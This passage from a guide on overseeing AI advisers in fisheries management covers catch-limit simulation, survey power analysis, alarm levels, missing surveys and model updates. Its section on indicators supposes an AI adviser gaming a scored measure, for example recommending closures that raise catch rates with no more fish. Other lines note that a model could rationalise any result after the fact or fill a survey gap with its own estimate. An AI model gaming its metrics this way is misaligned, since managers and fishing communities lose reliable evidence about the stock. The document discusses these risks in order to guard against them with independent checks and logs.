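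The manager should first find out what produced the 40%. Jonassen (2026) reports in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* that the mackerel advice doubled because the estimated spawning stock had passed a threshold. According to Norway's marine research institute (Havforskningsinstituttet, *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027*, 2026), the stock was only just above that threshold. A slightly lower estimate could therefore have led to very different advice.

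The small fishery's rule has no threshold. It sets the limit at 25% of the estimated stock, and the estimate has risen from 400 tonnes to 560. With the same growth rate and capacity as before, a stock of 400 tonnes should be about 420 tonnes a year later, after a catch of 100. The extra 140 tonnes could come from an exceptional year class or from a faulty survey, like the one that overestimated cod in 1986.

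Next, the manager tests the rule in simulation. A permanent limit of 140 tonnes would fail even if the estimate were right, because the stock can never grow by more than 125 tonnes a year. If the limit is recalculated each year from accurate estimates, the stock settles at 500 tonnes and the catch at 125. If the estimates are always 40% too high, the stock settles at 300 tonnes and the catch at 105. The people who depend on the fishery would have to decide whether they could accept that outcome.

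A second adviser, which gives little weight to a single survey, estimates the stock at 420 tonnes and recommends a limit of 105. A 15% cap on yearly increases would allow 115. The table shows the stock a year later under each limit.

| Limit (tonnes) | If the stock is really 400 | If the stock is really 560 |
|---|---|---|
| 105 | 415 | 578 |
| 115 | 405 | 568 |
| 140 | 380 | 543 |

At 105 or 115 tonnes, the stock grows in both cases. If the first adviser is right, the cap reduces the crews' catch by 25 tonnes in the first year, but those fish are still in the water a year later, so crews lose fairly little by waiting for another survey.

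The manager has also written down two grounds for overruling the adviser. The limit cannot rise if the yearly survey is missing, and it returns to 100 tonnes if the next survey finds fewer than 475 tonnes. With a limit of 115 tonnes and a typical survey error of 10%, the 475-tonne test would be wrong about 5% of the time in either case. It would be wrong much more often if the same fault affected both surveys.

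A human reviewer could ask crews whether they have been catching unusually many young fish. If they have, a large year class is more believable, though the fish may still be too small to sell. If they haven't, the case for 140 tonnes is weaker. Either way, the manager can reasonably set the limit at 115 tonnes for one year and use the next survey to decide whether to raise it again.

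## What to monitor once the advice is followed

The manager in the example has set a limit of 115 tonnes for one year. Before the next survey, each adviser should write down a forecast. The first adviser thinks the stock is 560 tonnes and so expects 568 a year later. The second thinks it is 420 tonnes and expects 427. With a typical survey error of 10%, the 95% range for the survey result is 457 to 679 tonnes if the first adviser is right, and 343 to 511 if the second is right.

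These ranges define in advance which counts would show that a forecast was wrong. A count of 400 tonnes would fall outside the first adviser's range, and a count of 600 would fall outside the second's. A count of 480 would fit both, so the manager would have to wait another year. A count of 300 would fit neither, much as the 1999 mallard count exceeded the predictions of all four models. If nobody had written the forecasts down, a language model could produce a plausible explanation for any of these results.

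The advisers should also forecast the stock under limits of 100 and 140 tonnes. Nobody can check those forecasts this year, but the manager may use one of those limits later.

### Measurements that don't depend on the adviser

The survey must not rely on the adviser's model or on data that the advice distorts. Northern cod showed the danger of relying on catch rates, and Coetzee and Shabangu (2025), in *The importance of regular hydroacoustic biomass surveys off South Africa*, give more reasons to avoid them. In the sardine and anchovy fishery, skippers tell each other where the fish are, and long-range sonar helps them find schools even when fish are scarce. Factories also limit each boat's daily deliveries, so a boat may land the same amount from a huge school as from a modest one.

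*Low recruitment drives the decline of red porgy* adds that closing an area or a season can stop catch rates from reflecting the number of fish. If an AI adviser recommends closures, following its advice would therefore change the data people use to judge it.

An agency could also lose its independent check on the advice if it uses one AI system both to count fish in sonar images and to recommend the catch limit. A single fault could then inflate both the count and the limit. Staff should keep the raw images and recount a random sample by hand. They should also score the adviser against these hand counts rather than a stock assessment, which may share the adviser's assumptions.

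### Fifteen surveys to detect a 5% decline

Even an independent survey can take a long time to reveal a bad policy. Gerrodette (1987), in *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, derived a formula for the number of surveys needed to detect a steady percentage change:

n(n − 1)(n + 1) ≥ 12 × (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / (ln(1 + r))²

Here n is the number of surveys, r is the yearly change, and s is the standard deviation of the survey's errors on a logarithmic scale. z₁ depends on the rate of false alarms the manager will accept, and z₂ depends on the chance the manager wants of detecting a real trend. For a test at the 5% level for change in either direction, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detection, z₂ is 0.84.

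Suppose a stock falls by 5% a year and s is 0.3, so a typical survey is off by about 30%. The right-hand side is then about 3,220. Fourteen surveys give 2,730 on the left and fifteen give 3,360, so the manager needs fifteen. The fifteenth survey takes place 14 years after the first, when 51% of the stock is gone. If the errors were half as large, ten surveys would be enough, and the loss would be 37%.

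The table uses the same formula for other rates of decline, with s at 0.3.

| Yearly decline | Surveys needed | Stock lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28 | 42% |
| 5% | 15 | 51% |
| 10% | 10 | 61% |
| 20% | 6 | 67% |

Managers detect fast declines sooner than slow ones, but by then they have lost more of the stock. If a stock falls by 5% a year, the chance of detecting a statistically significant decline after five surveys is about 8%, although 19% of the fish are already gone. An agency that reports "no significant decline" after five years of following an AI adviser has therefore learned almost nothing about whether the stock is declining slowly.

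The formula assumes that the stock changes at a constant rate, that surveys take place at regular intervals, and that their errors are independent and equally large. It also assumes that scientists know the size of those errors. If they have to estimate it from the scatter of the surveys around the trend, they need a slightly different calculation, given in Gerrodette's *Models for Power of Detecting Trends* (1991). This raises the fifteen surveys to sixteen and the ten to eleven. Errors that persist from year to year, like those in the cod assessments, can hide a real trend or create a false one. Good and bad years for young fish also add to the scatter, so s has to include that variation. Gerrodette advises treating the formula's answer as a minimum.

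### The goal and a place to compare

A manager should track forecast error and also the outcomes the policy is meant to achieve, such as the catch, crews' incomes and the number of fish left in the sea. Forecast error alone would not have revealed the problem with the low-capacity model in the earlier example, which forecast perfectly but still gave poor advice.

But those records would not have exposed the low-capacity model either, because the steady catch under its advice looks fine to anyone who doesn't know a larger one was possible. To find that out, managers need an area where they do something different, as Australia had on the North West Shelf. Pressey, Visconti and colleagues (2021), in *The mismeasure of conservation*, apply the same reasoning to nature reserves. They define a reserve's impact as the losses it prevents and the recovery it promotes, relative to what would have happened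 without protection.

A comparison area can also make trends easier to detect, but only if the two areas have similar good and bad years. Detecting a gap that widens by 5% a year takes 11 surveys if the two areas' surveys share 80% of their variation, but 19 if they vary independently, because the difference between them is then noisier than either one.

Some fish travel too far for this to work. For hilsa, a migratory fish of South Asia, *Developing a frame of reference for fisheries management and conservation interventions* recommends a dynamic baseline, which is an estimate of how the stock would have changed without the policy. The estimate depends on a model, and that model should not be the adviser's own.

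### Where to set the alarm

Waiting for a statistically significant trend is too slow to protect a stock, so managers should choose alarm levels in advance. Suppose they raise an alarm whenever a single yearly survey estimate falls below a set share of the stock's starting level, which earlier surveys measured accurately. The table compares a stable stock with one that falls by 5% a year.

| Alarm level | False alarm within 10 years, stable stock | Years for an 80% chance of an alarm, falling stock | Stock lost by then |
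|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of start | 71% | 6 | 26% |
| 60% of start | 36% | 8 | 34% |
| 50% of start | 10% | 11 | 43% |
| 70% of start, survey errors halved | 8% | 7 | 30% |

In the first three rows, managers can reduce false alarms only by accepting more late ones. The last row improves on the 50% level in both respects because its surveys are better. Requiring two low surveys in a row doesn't help much, since at the 70% level it gives about the same results as a single survey below 50%.

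Managers can set two trigger levels. If a survey falls below 70%, they could run a second survey or make a small temporary cut. If it falls below 50%, they could suspend the adviser's limit. They should test both levels in simulation first, including with errors that carry over from one year to the next, as Fiorentino did for the screening of landings records.

An alarm also needs an action attached to it. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *February 2026 Newsletter* (2026) describes the council's recommended cap of 45,000 on the Western Alaska chum salmon that pollock boats catch by accident each summer in one corridor of the Bering Sea. Four groups of boats each get a share. A group that reaches its share must close half of the corridor to its own boats until 31 August, and if it doesn't, it loses access to those areas for the whole of the next summer. The rule would be switched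 off when very large numbers of chum return to the Yukon River. The federal government still had to turn the recommendation into regulations.

### When a survey is late, partial or missing

The cancelled snow crab survey showed why managers need to set a rule for missing data in advance. In autumn 2025, a government shutdown stopped US federal scientists from finishing their assessments of Alaska's groundfish. The council set the 2026 limits using the 2024 reports, which included projections for 2026 (Rosen, 2025, *Without completed 2025 reports, federal fishery managers use last year's data*). An industry representative pointed out that this avoided a lapse in the rules, which would have halted fishing. Megan Williams of the conservation group Ocean Conservancy wanted more caution because early reports showed marine heatwaves and a smaller cold pool in the Bering Sea. This concern was reasonable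 because snow crab had starved under similar conditions.

The old data turned out to be too pessimistic for Gulf of Alaska cod. In December the council cut the cod limit from 23,670 to 21,826 tonnes, according to SeafoodSource's *NPFMC cuts Gulf of Alaska pollock quotas by 25 percent*. In February, with the 2025 survey included, it recommended 30,053 tonnes, 38% more. Some of the increase could come from the 2025 survey's new design. The council's scientists expected to hear in June how the design might affect the evaluation of some stocks, but the newsletter doesn't say whether cod was one of them.

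Carrying over the old limit also means that people who like it lose nothing when a survey is cancelled. An automatic cut gives the fishing industry a reason to help keep the survey going. With a 15% cut for each missing year, the small fishery's limit would fall from 115 tonnes to 98 after one missed survey and 83 after two. An AI adviser should not be able to waive this cut by filling the gap with its own estimate.

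Managers also need a rule for incomplete surveys. In autumn 2025 the trawl survey off the north-eastern United States completed only 258 of 377 planned stations, or 68%, according to NOAA Fisheries (2026). Staff made sure to sample every stratum (a zone of the survey area), then gave priority to species due for assessment in 2026. They also extended the survey to 9 December, because they judged late data better than none. The 1986 cod survey went wrong mainly because its timing changed, so assessors should check whether the late stations gave unusual results. Of the 91 strata used in the 2026 assessments, only three had less than a quarter of their planned stations completed. A manager could use a quarter as the cutoff and treat any stratum below it as missing.

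### What surveys cost and what they are worth

In South Africa, a survey of sardine and anchovy costs about 8 million rand. Coetzee and Shabangu cite an estimate that skipping the one in late 2024 would have cost the industry 500 million to 1 billion rand in 2025, or 60 to 125 times as much. The estimate assumes that managers would have cut catch limits by 15% or 30% to allow for the missing information. Some of the uncaught fish would still have been available later. If managers had kept the limits unchanged, the industry would have lost nothing at first, but the stock would have been at greater risk.

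Other studies suggest that some surveys could be less frequent. New Zealand changed two trawl surveys from every year to every second year, and a report from its Ministry for Primary Industries found little difference for the hoki, hake and ling assessments. *Can less be more?*, which examined blue whiting and herring, also found mostly small differences, with the largest usually occurring when there was no survey in the year of the assessment. These assessments also use catches and the ages of fish, so a missing survey affects them less than it would an alarm that depends on the survey alone. By Gerrodette's formula, surveying every second year means the 5% decline can be detected with 10 surveys instead of 15, but detection takes 18 years instead of 14, and the loss by then is 60% instead of 51%.

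Making each survey smaller has about the same effect. Coetzee and Shabangu removed survey lines from past data and found that halving the effort made the typical error 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. With errors 1.4 times as large, the manager also waits 18 years. The savings would be small, because South Africa pays for its research ship's crew, berth and maintenance whether or not the ship goes to sea. An agency can weigh the savings against the larger errors for its own fishery by simulation, as *Valuing changes in frequency of fish stock assessments* (2019) did for summer flounder on the US Atlantic coast.

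US surveys have become less complete, and budget cuts are only part of the reason. The north-eastern trawl survey completed 98% of its stations in spring 2025, 68% that autumn, and 73% in spring 2026, according to NOAA Fisheries' *2026 Spring Bottom Trawl Survey Completed in Northeast* (2026). The autumn 2025 survey lost 11 days to mechanical problems, 11 to bad weather, and one to the shutdown. If all the survey error came from having too few stations, completing 68% of them every year would raise the error by about 21%. Detecting the 5% decline would then take 17 surveys instead of 15. The region's shrimp survey has been on hold since 2023 and its clam survey since 2024.

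Bob Foy, who directs the federal science centre in Alaska, said that staff cuts had weakened the yearly trawl survey, according to Alaska Public Media's *Trump's cuts to fisheries science have industry and conservation groups sounding the alarm* (2025). Foy's staff still completed all of that year's planned surveys, Rosen reports, but the shutdown left them too little time to review the results. A later White House budget proposal would cut $19 million from fisheries surveys and data collection and put $5 million into new technology, according to SeafoodSource's *Trump proposes 41 percent cut to NOAA Fisheries budget*. New technology may eventually make surveys cheaper, but agencies need to run it alongside the old methods for several years before they can compare the results.

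### When the indicator becomes the target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Targets for nature reserves are a well-known example. Governments agreed to protect 17% of the world's land and 10% of its seas by 2020. Conservation researchers have criticised this kind of target because the cheapest way to meet it is to protect large areas that few people want to farm or fish, so the protected area can grow quickly while preventing little harm.

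The Alaskan council tried to avoid a similar problem with its chum cap. About 80% of the chum that pollock boats catch by accident come from elsewhere, mostly Russian and Asian hatcheries. With a cap on all chum, boats could have met the target by avoiding hatchery fish while still catching as many Western Alaska chum as before. The council also thought such a cap might lead boats to catch more Chinook salmon. It therefore chose a cap that relies on genetic tests to identify the Western Alaska fish.

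An AI adviser could exploit an indicator even if no one intended it to. Suppose crews catch 10 tonnes per trip on one fishing ground and 5 on another, and make the same number of trips to each. Closing the poorer ground raises the average catch from 7.5 tonnes per trip to 10, even though there are no more fish than before. A system trained to raise catch rates would probably learn to recommend such closures. A system trained to raise an index from a survey that always uses the same stations might recommend closures around those stations.

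Managers can prevent the second trick by choosing new random stations after setting the closures. They should also keep at least one good measure, such as a genetic estimate of the number of adults, out of the adviser's training and scoring. If the scored indicator rises for several years and the other measure doesn't, they should investigate before raising the catch again.

### Overrides

Each time someone changes a recommendation, the agency should record the original number, the new one, the reason and the eventual result. The Alaskan council already publishes part of such a record for salmon in Cook Inlet. For coho in 2026, its scientific committee cut the overfishing limit of 67,013 fish by 60% for scientific uncertainty, to 26,805. The council then cut that figure by 38% for management uncertainty, to 16,619. The published table shows who made each cut and how large it was, but not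 whether the cuts proved necessary.

The log should also include a preset date for judging the result, because estimates keep changing. After the Fraser River Panel overrode its staff in July 2026, it revised its own estimate of the run three times. If people can choose the date afterwards, they may pick the estimate that makes the override look best.

### When the developer updates the model

The council's scientific committee asked for last year's model to appear beside any new one in the Cook Inlet salmon assessments, as already happens for groundfish and crab. It also wants to review changes before the meeting that sets the limits. Both requests would suit AI advisers. Suppose the old version of an adviser recommended 115 tonnes last year. With this year's data, it recommends 120 tonnes and the new version recommends 135. Of the 20-tonne increase, 5 tonnes come from the new data and 15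 from the update.

Before using the new version, the agency should recheck:

- its results in the full set of simulated fisheries, including those that break its assumptions
- the size of its forecast errors, because the manager's definition of failure depends on them
- whether its answer changes with the wording of the question or when data are missing
- its recommendations for past seasons, using only the data available at the time.

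The last check may be weakened if the new version's training data describe how those seasons turned out. Seasons after its training cutoff are a fairer test, but there may be only one or two. People who review its advice also need fresh practice, since they may have learned to catch errors that the old version made and the new one doesn't.

Developers often replace language models within months, but detecting a 5% yearly decline can take 14 years. This is another reason to keep a tested version for several seasons. The agency should also avoid changing the adviser in the same year that the survey changes. The north-eastern trawl survey moved to a different ship in spring 2026. If a fishery there had also adopted a new AI adviser that season, managers would have struggled to tell whether an unexpected count was due to a change in the fish population, the ship or the advice.
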